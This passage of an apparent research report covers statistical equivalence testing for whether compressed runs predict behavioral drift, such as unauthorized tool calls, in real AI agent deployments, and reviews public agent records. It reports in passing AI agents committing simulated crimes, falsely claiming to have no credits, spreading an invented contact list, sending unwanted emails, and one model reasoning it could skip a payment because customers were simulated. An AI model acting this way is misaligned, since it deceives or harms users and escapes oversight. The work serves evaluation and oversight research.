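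In a trial of GM maize, 23 of 53 measured properties differed significantly from those of the conventional counterpart, but 44 were equivalent to those of the commercial varieties. The maize could have up to 74% more p-coumaric acid than the average commercial variety and still count as equivalent, but only about 2% more carbohydrate. Van der Voet and colleagues stress that these limits describe natural variation and are not safety limits. The method is reasonable because people have eaten the commercial varieties safely for years. Variation between deployments can support a margin in the same way only if those deployments also have a record of acceptable behavior.

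For two properties, the estimated variation between varieties was zero, which made the limits too narrow. The same could happen with agents if run-to-run noise accounts for nearly all the spread between deployments, because chance can then push the estimate of σ_dep² to zero or below. The margin would then be zero, and no study could pass.

Ward, Nemeth and colleagues (2012), in *Comments on the paper "A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences"*, raised two objections on behalf of companies that sell GM crops. The first was that the limits depend on which commercial varieties a company happens to plant, so two nearly identical GM crops could get opposite verdicts. They suggested a common set of limits based on historical data or new studies. For agents, that could mean publishing one margin for each type of deployment, instead of having each laboratory derive its own from the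 deployments it can observe.

Their second objection was that the statistical model ignored interactions, in which a variety does better at some sites than at others. In their simulations, ignoring them raised the false-positive rate of the test for differences from 10% to 29% or 36%. Van der Voet and colleagues replied that interactions matter, but that what they mean for equivalence must be judged case by case.

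The drift model above has the same limitation because it has no term for compression affecting some deployments more than others. If compression overstated drift by 0.6 points for coding agents and understated it by 0.6 for customer-service agents, the averages could still match perfectly. A laboratory can look for such differences by replaying recorded histories and measuring the gap for each type of deployment.

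### How uncertain is the margin?

A standard deviation estimated from a few deployments can be far from the true one. The table shows how far, assuming normally distributed scores. The last column gives the range of margins compatible with an observed standard deviation of 0.6 points, after subtracting run-to-run noise of 0.2.

| Deployments | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) | Margin at 1.5 × σ_dep |
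|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 0.41 to 3.3 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.54 to 1.6 points |
| 16 | 0.74 to 1.55 | 0.59 to 1.4 points |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.65 to 1.2 points |

With four deployments, the margin is little more than a guess. Even with ten, the FDA's minimum, the upper end of the range is three times the lower end.

The estimate can also be too low if the deployments resemble one another. *On FDA's Approach to Demonstration of Analytical Similarity* (Yang, Novick and Burdick, 2016) shows that correlated lots make the original drug seem less variable than it is, which makes the margin too narrow. Deployments at a single company would probably be correlated too. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the observed standard deviation would typically be about 70% of the true one.

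#### Effect on the error rate

An ordinary equivalence test treats the margin as exact, so an estimated margin raises the chance of a false pass above 5%. *Statistical Considerations in Demonstrating CMC Analytical Similarity for a Biosimilar Product* shows this for the FDA's test and adds that larger samples do not correct the problem.

The reason is that both sources of error shrink at the same rate. With n lots of each product and equal spreads, the difference between the averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The estimated margin, 1.5 times the observed standard deviation, has a variance of about 1.125σ²/n. The test accounts only for the first variance, so it requires a safety distance of 1.645 × √(2/3.125), or about 1.32 true standard errors, instead of 1.645. The chance of a false pass is then about 9%, however large n is.

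#### Ways to correct it

One remedy is to estimate the margin from separate deployments and fix it before the test. If the running example's laboratory used eight deployments to set a margin of 0.85 points and the other eight for the comparison, the 90% interval would widen to about −0.11 to 0.71 and still fall within the margin. The 5% error rate would then hold for a margin of 0.85, but 0.85 might still be a poor estimate of 1.5 × σ_dep. Chow, Song and Bai (2016) report in *Analytical Similarity Assessment in Biosimilar Studies* that the FDA suggested a similar split for drug lots, but they consider it reasonable only when there are many lots to spare.

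Another remedy is to use the lower confidence limit of the margin. To keep the total error rate at 5%, the laboratory can allow 2.5% for the margin and 2.5% for the difference. With all 16 deployments, the margin falls to 0.59 points, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.03 to 0.63. The running example then fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past the margin, but the result is inconclusive because the interval also includes values within it.

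This method is safe but conservative. BIO proposed testing the effect size, the difference divided by the standard deviation, against a fixed limit of 1.5. A confidence interval for the effect size accounts for both sources of error at once, and *Statistical Considerations in Demonstrating CMC Analytical Similarity for a Biosimilar Product* finds that such a test keeps its stated error rate. In the running example, the interval's upper limit is about 1.1 deployment standard deviations by an approximate calculation, so the example would pass.

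Both precedents also include proposals that do the opposite and widen the margin when data are scarce. Van der Voet and colleagues do this by using the outer confidence limits. They argue that the typical variation between varieties is smaller than the variation people could safely accept. Chow and colleagues suggest an upper confidence bound for σ_R, partly because a company could otherwise fail by chance if it drew unusually uniform lots. With ten lots, their formula would widen the margin from 1.5 to about 2.7 observed standard deviations.

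There is no comparable reason to think operators could tolerate more variation in unauthorized tool calls than they already see. In the running example, using the upper limit would set the margin at 1.4 points, or 27 unauthorized calls a week. A laboratory with few deployments should therefore use the lower limit, which also gives it a reason to observe more deployments.

### Which deployments should count?

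One badly behaved deployment can nearly double the margin. Suppose one of the 16 deployments, previously at the average of 2.2%, instead reaches 6%. The standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 1.12 points and the margin from 0.85 to 1.66. Compressed runs could then be off by 33 unauthorized calls a week and still count as equivalent.

Combining different kinds of deployment has a similar effect. Suppose eight deployments are coding agents that average 1.7%, eight are customer-service agents that average 2.7%, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.3 points. The combined standard deviation is about 0.6, which gives nearly the same 0.85-point margin as before. For either group alone, the margin would be only 0.34 points. With the wider margin, the laboratory could accept compressed runs that overstated the coding agents' rate by 0.8 points, almost half the real rate.

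The laboratory should therefore define the reference deployments before it sees their scores. The definition could cover the agent's version, its permissions, the type of work, the number of calls per week and the dates. The laboratory should also list every deployment it examined and justify each exclusion, as with the FDA's lots.

Excluding deployments for bad behavior needs more care. The average real curve has to include the badly behaved deployments, because the compressed runs should predict them too. But they don't show how much variation is acceptable, so they shouldn't widen the margin. A laboratory can compare the compressed runs with all deployments but calculate σ_dep only from those that operators would be content to see again. That brings a safety judgment back into the calculation, but it may be an easier one, because an operator who can't say how many extra unauthorized calls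 are too many may still recognize a deployment that went wrong.

A safety cap keeps the margin from becoming too large if the reference group is still too varied. The laboratory would use 1.5 × σ_dep or the cap, whichever is smaller. With the earlier staffing limit of 0.5 points as the cap, the running example would be inconclusive at week 12. An operator with such a precise limit hardly needs σ_dep, but a rough cap can also help. If operators disagree about the exact limit but all consider 20 extra calls a week unacceptable, the cap is 1 point, and the runaway deployment can no longer raise the margin to 1.66.

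The FDA's draft allowed the agency to adjust margins that were "too wide or narrow", and BIO asked what that meant. A laboratory can avoid the same question by publishing a numerical cap on the margin in advance.

### Does any multiplier have a principled basis?

The FDA chose to multiply the standard deviation by 1.5 mainly because this worked for studies of a practical size. Chow and colleagues offer another rationale, starting from 1.25, the upper limit for the ratio between a generic drug and its original, and adding 0.25 in case the company tests the worst possible lot. This doesn't justify the multiplier, because 1.25 is a ratio of two averages and 1.5 is a number of standard deviations.

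The FDA wants a biosimilar's values to fall within the original's distribution, which is a more promising approach because it links the multiplier to an overlap. If two products have the same spread but their averages differ by 1.5 standard deviations, about 68% of one product's lots will fall in the range that holds the middle 95% of the other's. Someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough, and a laboratory that wanted 85% would need a multiplier of about 0.9.

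The argument that a compressed run can be as good a stand-in as another deployment does lead to a specific multiplier. Suppose a developer wants to predict the score of a new deployment. The average squared error of the prediction depends on what the developer uses as a stand-in:

- another deployment: 2σ_dep² + 2σ_run²
- a compressed run: σ_dep² + 2σ_run² + δ²

Here δ is the difference between the compressed and real averages, and the compressed runs all simulate a typical deployment. The second error is no larger than the first when δ is at most σ_dep, so the multiplier is 1 and the margin in the running example is 0.57 points instead of 0.85. Before rounding, the interval's upper end is 0.572 and the margin is 0.566, so the comparison narrowly fails. If the developer predicts from the average of all 20 compressed runs, which is less noisy than a single run, the margin rises to 0.60 and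 the comparison passes.

Even this multiplier suits only predictions about one deployment at a time, because chance differences partly cancel over many deployments and bias does not. Across the running example's 16 deployments, chance differences would typically put the predicted weekly total off by about 48 unauthorized calls, while a bias of 0.57 points would put it off by about 180. To keep bias from adding more error than chance does, the developer would need a margin of 0.15 points, or about a quarter of σ_dep. That is below the 0.27-point floor for the example's data, so the study could not pass.

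## Do existing records of long-running agents give a usable estimate of variation between deployments?

So far, every estimate of σ_dep, the spread between deployments, has come from invented data. An estimate from real data requires several copies of the same agent that work for different users and don't influence one another. It also requires scores for each copy, measured the same way at regular intervals and published separately, because the spread can't be calculated from an average curve.

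None of the main public records meets all these conditions. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated towns of AI agents, and *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated vending machine businesses. The *AI Village dataset* (AI Digest) covers a group of agents that use real computers and the internet. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) invited researchers to attack six agents, and *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) followed a single assistant. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) and *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describe AI-run vending machines in real offices.

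| Record | What ran, and for how long | Independent copies | Score over time | Spread between copies published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Five simulated towns of ten agents, 15 days each | "Several" runs per town, one reported | Crimes and other indicators | No |
| Backlund and Petersson | Simulated vending business, up to 222 simulated days | Five per model | Net worth, sales, tool use | Yes |
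| AI Digest | One group of agents, since April 2025 | One | None fixed | No |
| Shapira and colleagues | Six agents on two chat servers, two weeks | None | None | No |
| Brady | One agent, 23 days | One | None fixed | No |
| Andon Labs | Seven real vending machines, months | At most seven, with six models | None, only incidents | No |
| Anthropic | Four real vending machines, months | Unclear | Profit, all locations combined | No |

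### Five simulated towns

Emergence World had five towns, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The agents could vote on laws, trade credits and write blog posts, and they died if they ran out of energy. One indicator was the cumulative number of crimes, meaning successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by the developer, Emergence AI, gives these totals.

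| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Steep, then flat |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | Ends after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Almost flat, all dead within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Flat |

Cumulative crime counts can mislead when agents die. Emergence AI reports that the mixed town's curve flattened when seven of its ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. Akkil and colleagues suggest instead that the behavior had run its course or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. Deaths also distort the comparison between the Gemini and Grok towns. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it lasted almost four times as long, and both had roughly 4.6 crimes per agent per day.

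Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed town's crimes by agent adds up to 237, not 352. The most likely explanation is that the two totals use different definitions of crime, because Emergence AI's *Emergence World* repository includes intimidation in its crime indicator and the paper does not. If the totals instead came from different runs, they would be the only published indication of how much results vary between runs of the same town.

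The spread between the five towns can't serve as σ_dep because the towns ran different models. Their totals have a standard deviation of 286 crimes, so a multiplier of 1.5 would give a margin of 428. With that margin, compressed runs of the Claude town could average 400 crimes and still count as matching a town that had none.

Repeated runs of the same town would be more relevant. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the numbers varied but the overall outcome did not. They don't give the number of repeats or the spread, and their figures show one "representative" run per town. They acknowledge this and make no statistical claims about which model is better. The overall outcome could stay the same even if the numbers varied widely, since Gemini towns with 400 and 1,000 crimes would both fit the description of a violent town whose agents all survived.

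The log release does not fill this gap because, according to the paper, it will include only the representative runs. As of June 2026, the project's repository contained documentation and summary results, and listed the tool-call data for the five towns as "coming soon".

Even if all the repeat runs were released, they would capture a narrower kind of variation than σ_dep. Every run of a configuration starts with the same ten characters, the same rules and empty memories. In the earlier model, such runs share one deployment effect bᵢ and differ only in the noise eᵢⱼ. They would still show how far two groups of agents can diverge by chance alone in 15 days.

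### Agents that share an environment

The ten agents in a town are not ten independent deployments, because each agent's behavior depends on the others'. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude town and three in the mixed town. With one reported run per town, some of these differences may be due to chance.

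The AI Village provides more direct evidence. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list that every other agent came to believe in, wasting more than eight hours. When the agents competed to play the most games, they copied one another's choices from the group chat. In repeat experiments without that shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

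Dependence reduces the amount of information in the data. If every pair of n agents has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones.

Dependence also distorts the spread in a direction that is hard to predict. Agents that copy one another make the margin too narrow, as correlated drug lots do, but agents that compete for the same credits or take on different roles may drift further apart. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, one committed 114 crimes, another committed 102, and the third committed three. One group isn't enough to show which effect is stronger, so a laboratory should count the whole group as one deployment.

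Each agent in Agents of Chaos had its own virtual machine, but the agents were not independent. The four that ran Kimi K2.5 shared one Discord server, the two that ran Claude Opus 4.6 shared another, and Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices spread from agent to agent. Humans also prompted most of the agents' actions, and 20 researchers looked for ways to break the agents, so a count of failures would partly measure the researchers' effort. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

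Real deployments also share some influences, such as an update to the underlying model. A laboratory can account for an update if it knows the date, but it can't remove the effects of months of conversation between agents.

### Real work with only one copy

The AI Village is the longest record of agents doing real work. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes more than 15 agents that work together for four hours every weekday, usually on a new goal each week, and keep their memories throughout. AI Digest's dataset holds about 1.14 million turns of computer use by 31 agents, and researchers can apply for access. They could extract a drift curve for each agent, but the village has only one instance of almost every model, so they could rarely compare two deployments of the same model.

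For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and began treating its own misclicks as system bugs too. Tekofsky can't tell whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit. Running several copies with separate histories would show this, and a laboratory also needs such copies to estimate σ_dep.

The one exception is a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for four months with different supporting software. Binksmith reports no major difference between the two copies, but the comparison was informal and both worked in the same village. Even two independent copies with precise scores would give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

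The village itself also changed. After agents sent unwanted emails, its organizers began requiring approval before an agent contacts anyone. A curve of unsolicited emails would probably fall at that point even if the agents' tendencies stayed the same. AI Digest publishes a dated log of changes to prompts, tools, models and memory, and tells researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behavior over time.

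Springdrift is a smaller record with the same problem. Brady's agent worked on 19 of the record's 23 days and used seven models. Its safety checks rejected or modified 37% of what they evaluated, partly because Brady was still adjusting their thresholds. Brady promises redacted logs with 24,035 entries on the agent's operations and calls for comparisons across several instances. Splitting the 23 days into weeks would not create new deployments, because every week has the same user and the same agent memory.

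### Records with several copies

Vending-Bench shows the spread between runs of the same model. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and plotted the average score by simulated day, with a band of one standard deviation. For the two best models, they also plotted each run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final net worth averaged $2,218, and its worst run ended at $476. The standard deviation must be at least about $970, which is its value if the other four runs were identical. A margin of 1.5 standard deviations would then be at least $1,460, or about two-thirds of the average.

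All five runs started with the same $500 and the same instructions, so this spread is again run-to-run noise, and its effects were large. In the shortest run, for example, the agent believed its orders had arrived when they were still on the way, failed to stock the machine and eventually tried to contact the FBI. The runs also ended on different days, so the later part of the average curve averages fewer runs.

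Newer benchmarks simulate longer periods but still score agents mainly on money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the updated benchmark covers a simulated year and averages the final balance over five runs per model. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several other shop benchmarks that judge agents mainly by their accumulated economic results. Profit is a poor substitute for a safety score because an agent can increase its profit by refusing refunds it owes.

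Records from real shops would be better evidence. Project Vend grew from one machine in San Francisco to four in three cities, but Anthropic's profit curve combines all the locations, so it doesn't show how they differed. Anthropic also changed the model, tools and instructions during the project. It describes a single shopkeeper agent, Claudius, running all the shops, so they may not have been separate deployments.

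Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, came closer to a replicated fleet, with seven machines serving more than 500 people in the offices of several companies. If all seven had run the same agent, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would have been 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, which is rough but informative. However, the machines used six models, and the report describes anonymized incidents instead of giving a score for each machine. The agents' language reportedly seemed to become more extreme over time, which a weekly score could have confirmed. Customers also tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site, so differences in their efforts would have caused some of the variation between machines.

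The fleet has since become more varied. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* mentions a shop in San Francisco and a coffee shop in Stockholm, where the agent also handles permit applications. Pooling a café with vending machines would inflate σ_dep, as pooling coding and customer-service agents did in the earlier example. No developer appears to have published regular behavior scores for each deployment in a real fleet.

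### Why simulated deployments can't replace real ones

Measuring how much real users and tasks vary requires data from real deployments. A simulator could produce hundreds of independent copies with different users, but its designer decides how much those users differ and so largely determines σ_dep. A laboratory that took its margin from simulated deployments could therefore widen the margin by making the simulated users more varied.

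The rules of a simulated world also affect the scores. Agents in Emergence World need "influence", and their instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, while warning that violence is criminal, so the number of crimes depends partly on this reward. All five towns had the same weather and news schedules, which is a sensible control for comparing models but removes a source of variation that real deployments would have.

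Agents may also recognize a simulated deployment, just as they may a compressed run. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer, quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. AI Engineer's summary presents this problem as a reason for moving to real businesses. A real setting does not remove the problem entirely. In the AI Village, where agents send real emails and publish real websites, Gemini 3 Pro still described the date as a day "in this simulation".

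### The smallest useful data release

A developer could publish enough data to calculate a margin by releasing a 120-row table, with one row per week for each of ten deployments over 12 weeks. The AI Village dataset is thousands of times larger, but it can't be used to estimate σ_dep, the variation between deployments, because it covers only one group of agents.

| What to publish | Minimum | Reason |
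|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Ten copies of one agent doing the same type of work, with separate users and memories | Fewer copies give a very uncertain spread |
| Score | Number of tool calls and number of unauthorized calls | A percentage alone does not show how noisy it is |
| Frequency | Every week for 12 weeks, starting on the first day | Readers can combine weekly counts but can't split monthly ones |
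| Replays | Two sandbox replays of each deployment's requests | Replays help separate run-to-run noise from σ_dep |
| Label check | A random sample of calls from each deployment, labeled by people | Labeling errors may differ between deployments |

Ten deployments is a compromise because, in the running example, adding six deployments to the first four raised the lower limit for the margin slightly more than adding another 20 did. The equivalence test would need a separate set of deployments.

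The counts matter because a deployment with few tool calls has a noisy score. If an agent makes 500 calls a week and each has an independent 2.2% chance of being unauthorized, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of about 0.66 points, which is more than the 0.6-point spread between deployments in the running example. A developer that can't run replays could subtract this counting noise instead, but the resulting margin would be too wide if other sources of noise were large.

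Emergence World shows why people should check an AI classifier's labels. When Akkil and colleagues compared a classifier's deception flags with the simulation's records, they could confirm only 12 of 28 in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases of agents falsely claiming to have no credits, more than in any other town, although its agents committed no crimes. The sample that people check should include calls labeled as authorized, because checking only the flagged calls would not reveal how many violations the classifier missed.

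The metadata could follow the AI Village's example, with a date for every change to the model, instructions, tools or memory. Each weekly row should give the number of interactions, so that other researchers can choose their own clock. For each deployment, the developer should publish:

- the type of work, the agent's permissions and the start date
- the end date and the reason it ended, if it stopped early
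- any contact with other agents, and any organized attempts to trick it
- whether its operator would accept the same behavior again

The last item shows which deployments shouldn't widen the margin, and the developer should explain why it left any out. None of this requires publishing users' conversations.

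## What can be reported when no margin can be justified?

A laboratory may have good data and still lack a margin it can defend. In that case, Koobs and Koning would replace the verdict with the smallest margin the data support, so that readers can decide whether it is small enough.

### The smallest margin that passes

Koobs and Koning call this number a data-dependent margin, written Δ̂. It has to satisfy:

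Pr(|δ| < Δ̂) ≥ 1 − α

Here δ is again the true difference between the two averages, and α is the accepted error rate. If many laboratories ran the same study with α set to 5%, their values of Δ̂ would vary, but at least 95% of the laboratories would report a Δ̂ larger than δ.

A laboratory can find Δ̂ by inverting the equivalence test, which means considering every possible margin and identifying the point where the result switches from fail to pass. For TOST, this margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, about 0.57 points in the running example.

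The guarantee follows from the error rate of the individual tests. Suppose the true difference is 0.6 points. Δ̂ can fall below 0.6 only if the test at a margin of 0.6 passes, and that test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any other true difference, so the guarantee holds even when the true difference is unknown.

The method also applies to the whole curve. In the running example, the week 4 interval extends farthest from zero, to −0.77, so Δ̂ for all six weeks is 0.77 points. For the single comparison in the earlier pilot with three curves on each side, Δ̂ would be 1.04 points.

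Δ̂ adds no information for a reader who already has the 90% interval. Koobs and Koning describe it as an upper confidence limit and trace the idea to work on drug trials in the 1970s. Their main contribution is to prove what a decision maker can do with the number.

### From a margin to a decision

Suppose an operator pays $50 to repair each unauthorized action that the compressed runs failed to predict. At 2,000 calls a week, an error of 0.77 points means about 15.4 such actions, or $770 a week. A part-time reviewer who costs $300 a week would catch ten of them, lowering the limit to $300 + 5.4 × $50 = $570.

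If the true error is below 0.77 points, both limits hold, and so does the limit for any other option the operator thinks of later. The operator can therefore look at Δ̂ first, work out the options afterward, and still have 95% confidence in the limit for whichever option it picks. This requires only that a larger error never costs less than a smaller one. Koobs and Koning build on an earlier result that covered only the option with the lowest limit. Their version covers every option, so an operator who can't hire anyone still knows its losses should stay below $770 a week.

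This operator would have learned less from a pass at a margin of 0.8 points, which would have supported a limit of $800. A fail at 0.7 points would have supported no limit.

When understating the rate and overstating it have different consequences, the laboratory can report a limit for each. In the running example, the compressed runs understate the rate by less than 0.77 points and overstate it by less than 0.57. Each statement has an error rate of up to 5%, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 10%.

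### Choosing the confidence level afterward

Readers may also want to choose the confidence level themselves. In the running example, Δ̂ at week 12 is 0.51 points with 90% confidence, 0.57 with 95% and 0.70 with 99%. If a report plots these values as a curve and lets each reader pick a point, the guarantee for each point still assumes that the reader chose the level before seeing the curve.

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a difference is smaller than 0.6 points and, if the data allow that claim, makes it at the strictest of three error rates (1%, 5% or 10%) that they allow. If the true difference is exactly 0.6 points, the laboratory will make the false claim at the 1% level in 1% of studies, at the 5% level in another 4%, and at the 10% level in another 5%.

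In *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023), Koning measures the damage by weighting each false claim by 1/α, so a false claim counts 100 at the 1% level and 20 at the 5% level. The average over all studies should be at most 1. A laboratory that always uses 5% meets this standard, since 5% × 20 = 1. The laboratory that chooses its level afterward scores 1% × 100 + 4% × 20 + 5% × 10 = 2.3, so its stated levels greatly understate its risk of false claims.

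#### E-values

Koobs and Koning repair the curve with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that measures evidence against a null hypothesis and averages at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis at fair or worse odds, so a large payout is unlikely if the hypothesis is true. A claim at level α requires an e-value of at least 1/α, which is 20 for the 5% level.

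This rule keeps Koning's average at or below 1 however the reader chooses α. A false claim at level α counts as 1/α, and the laboratory can make that claim only if the e-value is at least 1/α. The count therefore never exceeds the e-value, whose average is at most 1.

A simple e-value for the running example uses z = (Δ − d)/SE, the distance from the observed difference to the margin in standard errors:

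e = exp(λz − λ²/2)

The laboratory has to fix the constant λ in advance. A λ of 2.45 gives the smallest margin at the 5% level. The lower margin has a matching e-value, and the e-value version of TOST uses the smaller of the two, which here is the one for the upper margin. The table treats the standard error as known, which lowers the ordinary 95% margin from 0.57 to 0.56 points.

| Confidence | Δ̂ if the level is fixed in advance | Δ̂ if the reader may choose afterward |
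|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 points | 0.64 points |
| 95% | 0.56 points | 0.68 points |
| 99% | 0.66 points | 0.79 points |

At 95% confidence, the margin now lies 2.45 standard errors from the observed difference instead of 1.645. Restoring the original distance would take about 2.2 times as many curves. According to *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022), e-value intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, as ordinary intervals do, and their extra width is smallest when the study's size and confidence level turn out as planned.

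A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this drawback entirely, because every p-value with this guarantee is one divided by an e-value, according to a proof by Koning cited in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026). A laboratory that knows its readers will all use 95% should therefore use the ordinary margin. The e-value curve makes more sense for a public report whose readers have different stakes. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) applies the same reasoning when even the list of possible decisions depends on the data.

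E-values are also easy to combine. At a margin of 0.6 points, the running example has an e-value of about 5.5, well below the 20 needed for a claim at the 5% level. If a second, independent study of the same comparison also gave 5.5, the laboratory could multiply the two and get about 30, which would be enough. For two analyses of the same data, such as scores from two different labelers, it would have to average the e-values instead. A related construction lets the laboratory check the results repeatedly as data come in.

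### The case for a margin fixed in advance

*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes a test at the smallest margin that passes as a "pathological case." Such a test always passes, because the laboratory chose the margin to make it pass. It passes even if the true difference is larger than the margin, so it does not control false positives.

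Ng raises a related problem in *Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority* (2003). Testing many margins and reporting the narrowest one that passes doesn't inflate the error rate, but it is much like choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data. If the laboratory repeated the running example with the same number of curves, the new study would pass at 0.57 points only about half the time, because its Δ̂ is as likely to be above 0.57 as below it. Ng concludes that such results are more exploratory than confirmatory.

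Koobs and Koning accept both observations but consider them irrelevant. They argue that researchers should compare statistical methods by how much they help with decisions, and that an upper limit that holds 95% of the time helps more than a verdict based on a doubtful margin.

They are right about the guarantee. A test at Δ̂ passes in every study where the true difference is larger, but those make up at most 5% of all studies. The statement "the difference is below 0.57 points" is therefore as reliable as any other 95% limit. It becomes misleading when the laboratory shortens it to "the curves are equivalent," because any laboratory could then claim the same, however poor its study. Ng's calculation also shows that a laboratory should expect about an even chance of failing if it adopts 0.57 as the fixed margin for a repeat study of the same size.

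Regulators have not taken up the proposal. The EMA's 2005 guideline recommends fixing the margin in the trial protocol, and the 2025 draft meant to replace it still explains equivalence through a fixed margin.

Campbell and Gustafson's examples show that fixing the margin early is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Two large trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their planned margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and related events. FDA advisers later judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, the company had set no non-inferiority margin. The FDA still accepted non-inferiority because the upper confidence limit for the difference in a measure of blood sugar was 0.3 percentage points, below the usual margin of 0.4 for insulins.

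Nobody could have tuned the insulin margin to fit that trial. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a test is valid only if its margin is independent of the data, regardless of when the margin is written down. Drift research has no customary margin, so in practice a laboratory can demonstrate independence only by committing to a margin before it sees the data.

Whether a decision needs a fixed margin depends largely on who benefits from a pass. If a developer's laboratory tests whether compressed runs are good enough to approve a release, the developer should have to commit to a margin first. Otherwise, people who see a result of 0.57 will tend to convince themselves that 0.6 was always acceptable. A margin should also be set first for a contract with a penalty above a certain error, and for any published claim that two curves are equivalent. An operator that plans its own staffing and bears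 its own losses needs a fixed margin much less, because it can put Δ̂ into its cost calculation, as in the example above.

### Reporting several margins at once

Some researchers report verdicts at several margins, as Aledhari and colleagues did with 3, 5 and 7 points. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) did so in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, for a type of language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. They compared five ways of choosing the experts, in ten pairs, using the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

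| Margin (difference in loss) | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's main claim uses a margin of 0.03, and the full table lets readers see how much the claim depends on that choice. For the pair furthest apart, the 90% interval runs from −0.030 to −0.017, reaching the margin. With any noticeably smaller margin, not all ten pairs would have passed the equivalence test.

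Ternovtsii and Bilak justify the 0.03 margin with two results from the same study. Retraining one of the models from a different random start changed its loss by 0.013, and a standard design that they treat as clearly different beat the best of the five by 0.033. Neither result is independent of the data or shows that a difference of 0.03 is unimportant. The widest margin, 0.05, has a more obvious problem, because the standard design would also count as equivalent to the best of the five. The 90% interval for its advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041, which is entirely within that margin.

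The intervals also reflect only variation across 50 batches of test text, not variation between training runs. For the pair furthest apart, the gap in average performance over three training runs corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.012, roughly half the gap in the main comparison.

Listing Δ̂ for each pair would have been more informative than counting passes, because readers could then apply any margin to the values. Judging by the published intervals, the values run from about 0.01 to 0.03.

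### The Bayesian version

Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution to describe uncertainty about the true difference. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which represents what was plausible before the study, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is the range of differences that the analyst considers negligible, and it plays the same role as the range from −Δ to +Δ.

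With a flat prior, which favors no value over any other, the week 12 difference in the running example has about an 89% probability of being within 0.5 points of zero and a 96% probability of being within 0.6. An operator may find these probabilities easier to use than a pass or fail result.

Two common rules for judging equivalence from the posterior can disagree. One accepts equivalence if the probability inside the ROPE is high enough, such as 95%, and the running example passes it with a margin of 0.6 points. The other requires the central 95% of the posterior to lie inside the ROPE. In the example, that interval runs from −0.03 to 0.63, which extends past the margin, so the same data are inconclusive.

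Someone still has to choose the ROPE's limits, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing margin. Readers who accept the prior can choose any limits after seeing the data and look up the probability, without the penalty that e-values impose. But the prior can change the result considerably. Suppose the laboratory assumes beforehand that compression errors center on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The probability of a difference within 0.5 points then rises from 89% to over 99%. An optimistic prior can have the same effect as a generous margin and is harder to notice. A laboratory that uses this method should show the flat-prior result alongside its own.

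### What to fix before the data arrive

The preceding sections derived margins between 0.25 and 0.85 points for the same invented agent, each with its own justification. Suppose the true difference at week 12 is 0.6 points and the operator can tolerate only 0.5. A laboratory that committed to 0.5 before seeing the data would wrongly declare equivalence about 1% of the time, but that rate would rise to about 45% if it could switch to 0.85 afterward and cite the variation between deployments as its reason.

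Publishing a dated analysis plan before collecting the data (preregistration) prevents this if the plan is specific enough. A plan that fixes only the margin leaves many other ways to get a passing result, as the running example shows.

| What the plan should fix | What a laboratory could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Margin, the reason for it, and who chose it | Discover that 0.6 is a natural limit after seeing 0.57 |
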